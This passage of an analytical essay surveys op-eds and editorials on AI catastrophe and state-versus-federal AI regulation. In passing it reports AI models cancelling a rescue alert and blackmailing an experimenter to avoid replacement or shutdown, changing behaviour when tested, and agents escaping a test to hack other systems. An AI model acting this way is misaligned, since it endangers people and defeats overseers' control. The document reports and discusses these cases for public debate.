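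Readers of a published safety plan can't see whether the company is following it. An audit can check this, but it can't make up for a weak plan.

### The case against a patchwork

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued for national rules in testimony to Congress. He pointed out that Congress has overridden state rules for aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety, and credited the light national rules of the late 1990s with helping the internet grow (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He also quoted Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who wanted Congress to preempt even his own state's AI law because complying with it was so complex.

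If each of the 50 states passed one AI law, and each law cost a company $200,000 a year to comply with, the total would be $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but twice the revenue of a start-up that brings in $5 million. Companies also sell the same AI model everywhere and can't cheaply build a separate one for Illinois, so the strictest state can end up regulating the whole country, including people who can't vote for its legislators.

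The cost argument is weak against the laws on catastrophic risk. Most of SB 53's duties and the RAISE Act's main ones fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. The two laws also differ little, and *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls their convergence "overwhelming". A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send California the same facts well before its usual 15-day deadline. During the 2025 debate, AI Frontiers published an essay whose writers knew of no two state AI laws that a company couldn't obey at the same time. Illinois's audit requirement adds work but doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

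The complaint about democracy is harder to answer. New York and California are setting "de facto safety rules" for the country's frontier companies, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Vice President JD Vance said preemption was needed to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. His description is misleading for state AI laws in general. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, counted 1,065 state AI bills in 2025. It found that 448 were in states Trump had won, and that those states had signed more bills into law than the others had. But California, New York and Illinois all vote Democratic, so Vance's description fits the frontier laws fairly well.

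### The case for letting states act first

Supporters of state laws mostly agree that national rules would be better, but they don't want to give up state rules before Congress has written new ones. Ordinary preemption replaces state law with federal law, but the 2025 moratorium would have displaced state law without adding federal rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that failing to distinguish the two had confused much of the debate. It judged that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now, but that Congress could usefully begin with risks to national security.

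J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen wrote in a syndicated guest column that "waiting is itself a policy choice" (Branch (2026)). Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that if states could not regulate AI, companies could take their demands to Washington while state representatives could do nothing for their voters. Chuck Hagel, a former Republican defense secretary, reversed the usual argument about China in The Atlantic, writing that laws against deepfakes and AI-driven scams protect the country because weak rules leave "soft targets" for foreign governments, according to The Week's *Trump vs. states*.

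Catastrophic risk strengthens the case for a federal law, because an engineered virus wouldn't stop at a state border, federal agencies have weapons specialists and secret intelligence that states lack, and no governor can negotiate a treaty with China. It also strengthens the case against leaving a gap in the rules, since one disaster during that gap could do more harm than decades of untidy regulation. Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium in a 2025 guest essay for The New York Times. Even three years is a long time in this field, roughly the time between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos.

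The better argument seems to be that Congress should not preempt state laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act until it has passed something at least as strong. These laws spare small companies and cost large ones little. They also give the industry a reason to accept a federal law, which would replace them with a single set of rules. Companies would lose much of that incentive if Congress suspended the state laws first. The argument would weaken if dozens of states passed frontier AI laws that actually conflicted.

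Only a few of the signed articles on preemption deal directly with catastrophe. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, used Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilization-scale disaster to defend varied state laws. Juhyun Nam, a student at Duke University, complained in a 2026 guest column, *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*, that companies must report disasters to California but no public body has the power to respond. He wanted legal authority, agreed in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. Nam wrongly called SB 53 and the RAISE Act "proposed bills", but he identified a real weakness in both.

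### Editorial boards on preemption

The two editorial boards with the clearest positions disagreed. In *US Senate should strike AI regulation ban from budget bill* (June 2025), The Seattle Times, the largest paper in Cantwell's state, told senators to delete the moratorium. The board welcomed the rare alliance between Cantwell and Blackburn and complained that Republicans had "tucked" the ban inside a tax and budget bill. The Daily Item, a Massachusetts newspaper, reprinted the article as a guest editorial, so it gives the Seattle board's view, not The Daily Item's.

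Bloomberg's editors took the opposite position on 4 December 2025, a week before Trump's order. *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025) opens with the industry's success, including about $150 billion of private investment by the previous year. The editors then asked whether it was wise "to put 50 different US statehouses in charge" of regulating AI, pointing out that state lawmakers had introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024 and more in 2025.

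Counts of bills overstate the burden because most bills never become law. When the Senate removed the moratorium, Reason reported nearly 100 state AI laws and almost 1,000 pending bills. Many of the laws were narrow. The editors' preference for one set of rules also doesn't settle whether states should stop enforcing their own before Congress passes any. The Los Angeles Times board, which backed SB 1047, also preferred federal rules.

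Charleston City Paper's editorial board told Congress to regulate AI in September 2026, after the Obernolte–Trahan draft had linked federal rules to preemption. The headline doesn't show whether the board also wanted Congress to override state laws. Cantwell, who had defended the state laws, was also proposing a federal framework for frontier AI by that October. Londono thought such a framework would help only as a "unifying, preemptive statute" (*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, 2026).

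We found no editorials on preemption, the RAISE Act or SB 315 from The Wall Street Journal, the New York Daily News, Newsday or the Chicago Tribune, so their positions are unknown. The positions of the last three would be especially useful because those papers are published in the states that passed the two laws.

### The Washington Post after February 2025

The Washington Post should be a good test of an owner's influence because Jeff Bezos's memo committing its opinion section to personal liberties and free markets can be dated exactly, to 26 February 2025. Poynter's *At this point, you have to ask* reported that the memo left room for "other topics too", so it didn't stop the board from writing about AI. Bezos had reportedly been fairly hands-off for most of his first ten years as owner. David Shipley, the opinion editor, argued that The Wall Street Journal's pages had followed a similar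 policy for decades (WBHM's *Jeff Bezos’ revamp of ‘Washington Post’ opinions leads editor to quit*), but he didn't persuade Bezos and left.

No Post editorials on AI have turned up from before or after that date, so the two periods can't be compared yet. Even a full set would be hard to interpret. The House proposed its moratorium three months after the memo, so the board could not have taken a position on it under the old policy. AI was also changing quickly, and editors might have changed their minds even with complete freedom.

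Bezos's two principles, free markets and personal liberty, don't settle the question of preemption either. A believer in free markets might want one set of national rules or might want states to compete, and a believer in personal liberty might welcome a state privacy law. If the Post called for a single federal standard, that would therefore be weak evidence of Bezos's influence, since Bloomberg's editors did the same without his instructions. The evidence would be stronger if the Post's board had asked for binding safety rules before February 2025 and opposed all of them afterwards, especially if boards elsewhere hadn't moved the same way. The Economist, which also favors free markets, moved toward government intervention in April 2026.

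Two other kinds of evidence are available, but neither is about catastrophic risk. *The Bezos Post Editorial Page Has Become a Mouthpiece for Pro-Billionaire Propaganda* (Robinson, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, argues that recent editorials show how seriously The Washington Post has taken its new mandate. Robinson is a hostile critic who chose his own examples. Folkenflik examined three editorials for NPR and found that they matched Bezos's business interests. The Daily Beast's *NPR Blasts Washington Post Ed Board for Burying Financial Ties* repeated the finding.

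Bezos once admitted that he is "not an ideal owner" when it comes to the appearance of conflict. His interests in state AI laws are mixed, though. Amazon sells computing power to AI companies, which might gain from fewer rules, but it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose chief executive publicly opposed the moratorium. Bezos was clearly responsible for the memo and Shipley's resignation, but it is unknown whether he has changed the Post board's views on AI catastrophe.

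### The New York Times

The New York Times has published several prominent warnings about AI by outside writers, including the 2023 essay by Yuval Noah Harari and his co-writers and Amodei's 2025 essay. On 9 December 2025, two days before Trump signed his order, the paper ran a guest essay by Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, defending state AI laws (Klobuchar (2025), *State AI Laws Keep Us Safe*). None of these essays represents the editorial board's view.

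The board's own record up to August 2026 is unclear, because no editorial has turned up in which it takes a position on extinction, a pause, federal preemption or the RAISE Act. Although the paper is based in New York, the RAISE Act may not have been an obvious subject for the board, which had stopped endorsing candidates in New York elections in 2024, even before the paper cut back on editorials in general.

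The Times also has business interests in AI that readers of its editorials about AI companies should know about. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in May 2025 it agreed to license its articles to Amazon for use in AI products.

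## Columnists who kept returning to AI catastrophe

The New York Times's editorial board has left no clear record on AI catastrophe, but three of its columnists, Ezra Klein, Ross Douthat and Thomas Friedman, have written about the subject repeatedly. Columnists speak only for themselves, so they can take up a subject early and change position in public. Other papers, including The Nightly in Australia, the Oman Observer and The Daily Herald in Everett, Washington, have reprinted the Times's columns on AI, so many people read these writers without seeing the paper's editorials.

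### Ezra Klein

Klein moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018 and began spending time with people who build AI. *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023), a column of 12 March, describes them as "living with an altered sense of time and consequence". He often asked them why they worked on something they thought might end in calamity, and many said, when pressed, that they felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world. Klein believed cryptocurrency enthusiasts had lost perspective, and he was tempted to think the same of AI developers. He decided against it because AI, unlike cryptocurrency, was already doing remarkable things, such as predicting the structures of tens of thousands of proteins.

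Klein cited the same 10 percent estimate, from a 2022 survey of AI researchers, that Harari and his co-writers used later that month. That estimate was for disasters caused by a failure to control AI, while The Economist's 5 percent, from the same survey, was for extremely bad outcomes from any cause. The second category includes the first, so it can't be less likely, and the answers seem to have depended heavily on the wording or on who answered.

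Klein worried most about speed. He recalled the weeks before the first Covid lockdowns, when everybody could see a crisis coming but normal life went on. He wrote that people need time to deliberate and might not have it with AI. In The New York Times' *My View on A.I*, a podcast commentary from the same week, he expected change to accelerate to a rate "far faster than is safe for society". He concluded that people had to either adapt more quickly or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow the technology down, and that even doing both might not be enough.

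Klein's argument applies even to AI systems that do exactly what they are told, because those too could change work or warfare faster than a legislature can respond. Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, depends on what a system wants. Klein didn't say how much of a slowdown would be enough or who would enforce it, although he saw that if one company or country slows down, another has a reason to speed up.

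Klein's use of AI changed later than his opinion of it. *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment*, by asator, quotes a later column in which he admitted that for years he had found no place for AI in his daily routine. The models then improved over about six months, until he was using them much as he used search engines.

By December 2025, Ezra Klein had come to consider near-term harm to society more pressing than existential threats, according to an interview summarized in StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025). He wanted to protect children and prepare for lost jobs, and he warned against both paralyzing regulation and reckless acceleration. In his 8 March column, *The Future We Feared Is Already Here* (2026), he wrote that people had spent years asking "what happens if?" about AI and now had to ask "what happens now?" AI systems already seemed to recognize tests and change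 their behavior.

Klein's main example was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Negotiations had collapsed over whether the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyze commercial data in bulk. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and said that no Pentagon contractor could do business with it. Klein thought this would destroy Anthropic if it held up, though he doubted that Hegseth had the authority. Klein, who had asked in 2023 whether anybody could control AI, was now asking whether a government should be able to ruin a company for limiting how the government uses its AI.

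At the end of May, according to the summary in *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), he proposed a publicly controlled frontier model, subsidized computing power for universities and public agencies, and guaranteed government purchases of AI products that solve public problems. He complained that people had been so absorbed by their fears about AI that they had neglected their hopes for it.

Klein has worried throughout about public institutions falling behind, but his remedy has changed. A public frontier model would add one more developer to the race he described in 2023. It might give officials the expertise they badly need to judge private models, but it would not give people the time he once thought they lacked.

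### Ross Douthat

Douthat, a conservative and a Catholic, came to AI through his interest in religion and the supernatural. In his column of early March 2023, "The Return of the Magicians", he grouped AI with UFOs and the psychedelic drug DMT. He saw in all three a desire to meet or create a nonhuman mind that could help people make leaps they can't make alone. Livingston (2023), in *New Technologies, Old Attitudes*, was surprised that Douthat didn't mention that such bargains end badly for the humans in the old stories. A week after Douthat's column, Klein borrowed its image of summoning and turned it into a warning, writing that AI's builders thought they might summon demons and were "calling anyway".

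Douthat's 2025 *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive* uses "extinction" in a different sense, for customs and institutions that might not survive digital life. He argued that online substitutes for newspapers, friendship and courtship are often worse than the originals but replace them anyway because they are so distracting. That May he also interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who had forecast that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027 and bring either utopia or death. The cultural losses Douthat described could happen even if AI never becomes smarter than people.

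Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, compared himself to a European in about 1500 trying to understand the Americas from the reports of explorers, who had a strong reason to exaggerate because they wanted money for the next voyage. Some of the people he talks to expect AI to matter about as much as the internet, others expect another Industrial Revolution, and others expect a complete break in history, whether paradise or destruction. He wrote that the middle view turned out to be right for the Americas, because their discovery transformed the world without changing the fundamentals of human existence.

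In comparing AI to the European arrival in the Americas, Douthat placed his readers among the Europeans, though he acknowledged that some of the Europeans' decisions were "morally disastrous". The people already living in the Americas lost most of their population to disease and conquest, and for many of their societies the apocalyptic prediction was accurate. If AI becomes much more capable than humans, his readers may have more in common with the Aztecs.

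Douthat told readers to pay more attention to AI but said he couldn't tell them what decisions to make. He became a little more specific that month. In *How Fast Can A.I. Change the Workplace?* (2026), he had no doubt that AI could eventually replace many jobs, and questioned only how fast. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, a column aimed at the political left, he wrote that the left could aim either to protect human jobs even where machines are cheaper, or to let AI create wealth and tax it to pay everybody an income.

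Douthat gave "a hedge against a rogue AI" as one of his reasons for protecting jobs, which is the nearest he comes to a policy on catastrophe. He didn't develop the idea, but it has some force. A hospital or power company that has to switch off its AI can keep working only if it still has trained staff. But keeping them is expensive, and a company or country that does so will lose business to others that don't. A universal income doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, since people who live on it have no labor to withdraw.

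In June 2026, after Pope Leo XIV's manifesto on AI, Douthat returned to the subject of religion. In *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?*, he discussed the disappointment of skeptics who thought the pope should have called for resistance. Douthat's tone has become more urgent over three years, but he has never settled on a policy or said how likely he thinks disaster is.

The Times's opinion section also has a writer in the first of Douthat's three groups. In the August 2025 newsletter *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, Wallace-Wells (2025) recalled the alarming surveys of 2023 but took a calmer view, summarized in the subtitle, that AI is changing the world but probably not remaking it.

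### Thomas Friedman

Friedman writes about foreign affairs and treats AI mainly as a problem for the United States and China to solve together. In *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China*, Friedman (2024) compared the two countries to elephants looking at each other through a straw, and wrote that they now had much more to discuss than trade and Taiwan. According to Xiao (2025), in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, he equated the importance of cooperation on AI the following March with that of nuclear arms control since the 1970s.

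His fullest argument came in the late summer of 2025. Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, worked it out with Craig Mundie, a friend who used to run research and strategy at Microsoft. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI will soon be in almost every product. A Chinese company might make the world's best artificial hip, which would keep learning from the patient's body.
2. Few Americans would accept such a hip from a country they don't trust, and the Chinese would feel the same about American products. Trade would shrink until the two countries sold each other only soybeans and soy sauce.
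3. AI will also make criminals and terrorists far more powerful, and it may act on its own. Friedman calls it "quadruple-use": a person can use a robot to mow a neighbor's lawn or to wreck it, and one day the robot may choose for itself.
4. Governments could limit nuclear weapons because they owned them all. Private companies make AI, and anybody can get hold of it, so the two powers must build the safeguards into the technology.

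The safeguard is a "trust adjudicator", which would sit inside every AI system and approve or block each action. It would apply the written laws of the country concerned and, where there was no law, widely shared moral principles such as honesty. Mundie and some colleagues had trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it simple moral reasoning, and he thought the small experiment showed promise. American and Chinese officials would work in three groups on the technology, the law and the diplomacy, and countries that stayed out would lose access to the trusted systems.

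The plan assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to solve. Mundie's first principle is that only AI can regulate AI, so the referee would be an AI system that has to recognize harm reliably and resist being fooled by a smarter one. Engineers who could build that would already have made great progress on alignment. Enforcing local law in every device would also suit authoritarian governments, since Chinese law, for example, bans a good deal of political speech. People who run open-source models on their own computers could also try to remove the referee.

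The trade argument is better. A government that signs an arms treaty gets little except the other side's restraint, but one that joined Friedman's zone would keep its access to a huge market. That would give it a reason to comply even without inspections.

The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell disputed Friedman's evidence, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. Friedman had written that AI learned to translate without being programmed to, and that models scheme against people. Mitchell attributed both to the training data. She is right about translation, and Friedman mentioned that the data contained several languages.

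Her reply works less well for scheming. Friedman cited an experiment in which researchers told AI models that an executive planned to replace them, and then that the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. More than half of the models canceled the rescue alert. The researchers invented the situation, so the result can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But in a real emergency, canceling the alert would be just as deadly if the model were imitating villains from its training data.

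In April 2026 Friedman broke off from writing about the war in Iran to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model in *Anthropic's Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026). He described the model as a "step change" with large consequences for national security, in a passage that KHIT Blog's *Anthropic's Claude AI "Mythos" freakout?* (2026) reproduces. A month later, before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, he wrote that the two countries had a common enemy, because "two guys in a cave with a laptop" and the latest models could attack any society's critical infrastructure. Oman Observer published the column as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026).

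His remedy has stayed the same since 2024, but the main danger he describes has shifted from a new machine species toward people with hacking tools. This makes his case easier to accept, because both governments can already see the threat to their banks and power grids, and they could cooperate against criminal hackers without agreeing on a universal morality. But they also hack each other, and neither will be eager to limit a tool it uses.

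### Parmy Olson and Cal Newport on the same warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. Other Anthropic employees also posted warnings, and Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, and the computer scientist Cal Newport responded within a week. They disagreed about the danger but wanted similar things from the companies.

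Olson came to the subject by covering technology companies for Forbes and The Wall Street Journal, and she wrote *Supremacy*, a book about the race to build AI. Newport has been a consistent skeptic. In a guest essay for The New York Times in June, he criticized an Anthropic report that AI might be getting closer to designing its own successor. *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), a blog post praising the essay, mentions that he had proposed the company for a Nobel Prize in marketing. Newport published his September response on his own website.

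Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, argued that AI agents become more likely to deceive people, and harder to monitor, as they become more powerful, so it might be impossible to build superintelligence safely. Her main evidence was an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei had said on television that he agreed with Coxon. Olson wrote that if he meant it, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. She thought his most concrete proposal, to put outside auditors inside the companies, only postponed the problem.

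Newport gave a different account of that attack. He wrote that OpenAI had taken a technology that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and run many copies with poor containment, all to make quick progress on a hacking test. He compared this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a highway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more such incidents but no extinction, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and larger language models won't be enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as a science-fiction idea from the 1960s that lets people avoid discussing technical details.

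The two accounts of the Hugging Face attack are compatible, since OpenAI could have been reckless and its agents could also have shown that they will break into other people's computers to reach a goal. Olson and Newport disagree about what happens when a company is careful, and one attack on one company after a badly run experiment can't settle that. If Newport is right, ordinary safety rules for experiments should end most such incidents, whereas Olson's view implies that they will continue under good rules and get harder to detect as the models improve.

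Newport is least convincing when he says that the companies are "not able" to create superintelligence. He also writes that nobody knows whether such machines are possible, which doesn't support a flat denial. Developers haven't always needed to know in advance how to produce an ability. Friedman's example is translation, which they didn't program into language models, and several other skills also came from training larger models on more data. Self-improvement is no longer purely hypothetical either, as Klein wrote in March that AI was writing its own code.

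Olson's argument has weak points too. She quotes Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", and calls it alarming. But she says in the same passage that he tends to exaggerate, so his forecast gives her argument little support.

Her precedents for stopping are only partly helpful. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments. They met the following year to agree on safety rules, and the research resumed. That is a good model for pausing until safety rules are in place, but it doesn't fit her suggestion that superintelligence may be too dangerous to attempt at all. The biologists also depended on public funders, who could refuse to pay for forbidden work, while Anthropic depends on investors who want the work to continue. Her other example is the United Arab Emirates,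 which had never enriched uranium and agreed not to in return for American nuclear cooperation. Nobody has offered Anthropic anything comparable in return for stopping.

Olson answers the objection about money by arguing that many businesses would rather have small, cheap models than superintelligence, and she notes that OpenAI cut the price of its smaller Luna model by 80 percent in July. She argues that Anthropic could do very well by helping customers use the models it already has, in "the more boring role of IT provider". Newport also wants the companies to concentrate on useful products, but he wants outside intervention because he doesn't think they will reform on their own. He thinks research into self-improvement is a fantasy, so nothing should be lost by banning it. He and Olson would disagree only about a careful laboratory that kept building more capable models, which he would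 probably allow and she would not.

David Dayen of The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, suspected a financial motive. In *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, Dayen (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from slowing down, even though AI investment was propping up the wider economy. This is a good reason to distrust the companies' account of their motives, but it also makes a slowdown more plausible, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that saves it money. Olson's point about cheap models suggests the same thing.

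### John Thornhill and Peter Lewis

Thornhill, a columnist at the Financial Times, responded to the same warnings on 18 September in the column that The Straits Times reprinted. He thought people should pay attention when companies admit to releasing powerful models that they neither fully understand nor control, and when one former employee after another says the companies can't be trusted. He was scornful of Trump, who had said that the only control the industry needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ!) president".

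According to the column's summary, the danger is that a disaster will set off a furious public backlash, followed by excessive regulation. The headline, "Going faster will only slow AI down", presents safety as a way to protect progress. Nuclear power offers some support for this. Italians voted against nuclear energy in a referendum a year after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and the country closed its reactors. The argument is a shrewd one for a business readership, because even an executive who thinks extinction is nonsense can see the point. But it applies only to disasters that enough people survive for a backlash to follow, and it supports better safeguards rather than a halt of the kind Olson demanded.

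Peter Lewis runs Essential, an Australian research and communications company that has worked for the Labor Party. He has spent three decades in progressive politics, and his father was an honorary union leader. His Guardian Australia column *I have always seen myself as 'progressive'* (Lewis, 2026) responded to Amodei's visit to Canberra in April, when Anthropic signed a non-binding agreement with the Labor government.

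Lewis considered Amodei "not the worst of the gods", but objected that Amodei predicts the loss of up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs and carries on regardless. He sees AI as the latest stage in a concentration of wealth and power that began with globalization and continued with social media. The harms he lists are lost jobs, worthless culture, damage to democracy and harm to lonely people who turn to chatbots for company. He fears that a populist party could exploit these harms and that the government would have only itself to blame. His list doesn't include extinction or an AI system that acts on its own, although in June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal holding Medicare data.

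Even so, his remedy is to "slow the train down" with guardrails and red lines, which is close to what people who fear extinction want. He compares himself to the Luddites, who in his account broke machines to challenge the owners' power. He doesn't say where the red lines should be, which matters because his reasons support different ones from Olson's. Rules that protect clerks' jobs could still allow a laboratory to build a superintelligence, while a ban on self-improving AI would do little to protect those jobs from the models already on sale.

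### Columnists and their editorial boards

Klein wrote about slowing AI down 17 days before the pause letter, and more than three weeks before Bloomberg and The Guardian published their first known editorials on the subject. The position of the Times's editorial board is unknown, so Klein, Douthat and Friedman can't be said to have defied it. The paper regularly ran their columns on the danger, and it also published Wallace-Wells's and Newport's doubts about it.

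Olson is the clearest example of a columnist disagreeing with an editorial board. Bloomberg's editors wrote in 2023 that a pause would be a disaster for innovation, and in April 2026 they praised Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Five months later, Olson told Anthropic to stop its most advanced research. Bloomberg noted on her column that it reflects her personal views, and Newsday printed the note with the column.

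Thornhill was close to his paper's earlier position. A May 2023 article, probably a Financial Times editorial, also argued that governments should regulate AI before the public turned against it. Lewis went further than The Guardian's London editors, who had demanded stricter rules in 2023 but no slowdown. Thornhill's September column and Olson's don't show how either writer's view has changed since 2023.

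## Opinion articles by AI company leaders and researchers

Opinion pages have also printed articles by people who run AI companies, sat on their boards or did the research behind their products. These writers know the technology better than most columnists, but some stand to gain or lose a great deal from the policies they recommend.

### Toner and McCauley on OpenAI's board

Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with its members, in a statement that Fan and Nguyen quote in a law journal. Both left the board after he returned. The Economist published a guest essay by Toner and McCauley in its By Invitation section on 26 May 2024, shortly after two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned.

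Toner and McCauley argued that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and need outside regulation, Business Insider reported. OpenAI's nonprofit board had looked like a possible exception, but when it dismissed Altman, more than 90 percent of the staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. Toner and McCauley concluded that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially when the profits are immense, as quoted in TIME (2024).

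Former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had no product to sell, but they had a stake in defending the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, and they wrote that they stood by it. Altman had earlier tried to remove Toner from the board after she co-wrote a research paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, members of the new board, replied in The Economist that they didn't accept Toner and McCauley's claims about OpenAI. They had commissioned an outside review, which found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

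If the review is right, the crisis didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous product. It is still evidence against relying on boards, since a board that can't enforce a dismissal would probably struggle to hold back a profitable model. But the essay's general claim requires that every private arrangement would fail, and one failure at one company doesn't show that.

Toner later told TIME that more senior officials had asked for her views in 2024 than in any earlier year. The essay called for regulation only in general terms, but in a 2024 TED talk she recommended audits of the leading companies and a system for reporting AI incidents, like the one used for plane crashes.

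### Altman on democratic and authoritarian AI

On 25 July 2024, The Washington Post printed Sam Altman's "Who will control the future of AI?" Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes his claim that "there is no third option". Altman told Axios that whoever won that year's presidential election would have to make "some very substantial decisions" about AI.

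Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) lists his four requests:

- better security, so that hackers can't steal training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- much more infrastructure, from data centers to power plants;
- clear rules on exports and foreign investment, including which chips and data may sit in data centers abroad;
- an international institution for AI, perhaps like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses.

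The first three of Altman's four requests would help OpenAI directly, by protecting its secrets, supplying its electricity and clarifying where it could do business. The fourth is vague because its two models, the IAEA and ICANN, have very different powers. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants, while ICANN keeps web addresses consistent and cannot stop anyone from building something dangerous. A year earlier Altman had told senators to consider licensing the most powerful models, but none of the four requests would require a company to get permission before a release. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted a "general undertone" that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), published by the Center for AI Policy the day Altman's article appeared, agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls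 but found the rest inadequate.

His argument is strongest on misuse by governments, since a dictator with the best AI could spy on citizens and attack other countries. He leaves out the possibility that an American company builds a system nobody can control, in which case it wouldn't matter which country had been ahead. Geoffrey Hinton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from that danger in his TIME guest essay *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), calling it the one area where people can expect countries to work together, because they all have the same interest in surviving.

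Altman got much of the infrastructure he wanted. In January 2025 he stood beside President Trump at the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. International governance made less progress, and a month after the Stargate announcement the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit.

### Bengio on SB 1047

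*California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in Fortune on 15 August 2024, thirteen days before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047. It responded to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and start-up founder, who had argued in the same magazine that the bill would harm American AI. Bengio (2024) called the bill a "bare minimum", a phrase used a week earlier in a letter to lawmakers from Bengio, Hinton, computer scientist Stuart Russell and law professor Lawrence Lessig, which TIME reported.

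Bengio pointed out that the bill covered only the most expensive models and that its requirements were close to promises the big companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Turning the promises into law would stop a company from gaining an advantage by breaking them. He also wrote that society doesn't let drug or aircraft companies "grade their own homework". This is in tension with his praise for the bill's light touch, because he says in the previous paragraph that the bill relies on developers to assess their own risks. The bill addressed this problem by requiring yearly outside audits, but he didn't mention them.

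Bengio made a stronger case on open-weight models. In his example, people were using one such model to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms of service forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered that crime, but the example shows why safeguards that depend on terms of service fail once a model is public. Bengio, who has supported open source all his life, wanted a democratic process to decide which models are too risky to release, so that the most reckless company wouldn't decide for everyone.

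Bengio had no AI company for the bill to regulate. Fortune disclosed under his article that the office of Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, had facilitated it. Wiener's office then cited Bengio's and Hinton's support in a California State Senate press release. The article was therefore partly a campaign document, though this doesn't weaken Bengio's reasoning.

California's Assembly approved Senate Bill 1047 on 28 August 2024 (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*), and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) suggested that the veto could lead to more pragmatic policies. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. In a guest essay for TIME that December, *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, he disclosed his connection to LawZero and called for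 technical and policy solutions without backing a particular law.

### Amodei against the moratorium

Dario Amodei's guest essay in The New York Times appeared on 5 June 2025, while the Senate was considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He wanted the White House and Congress to create a transparency standard instead, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). Semafor reported that the standard would require leading companies to disclose their safety policies and how they were reducing risks. In a passage quoted by Quartz, Amodei wrote that without a federal plan, the moratorium would be "the worst of both worlds", because states couldn't act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so ten years was far too long to wait.

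Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opened his op-ed with a test in which the company's model threatened to reveal an experimenter's affair unless he dropped a plan to shut it down. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, who called the test "very contrived" and noted that people don't need a chatbot's consent to turn it off. That is true of today's chatbots, but the test examined what a model might try, and an agent with access to many computers could try more than blackmail.

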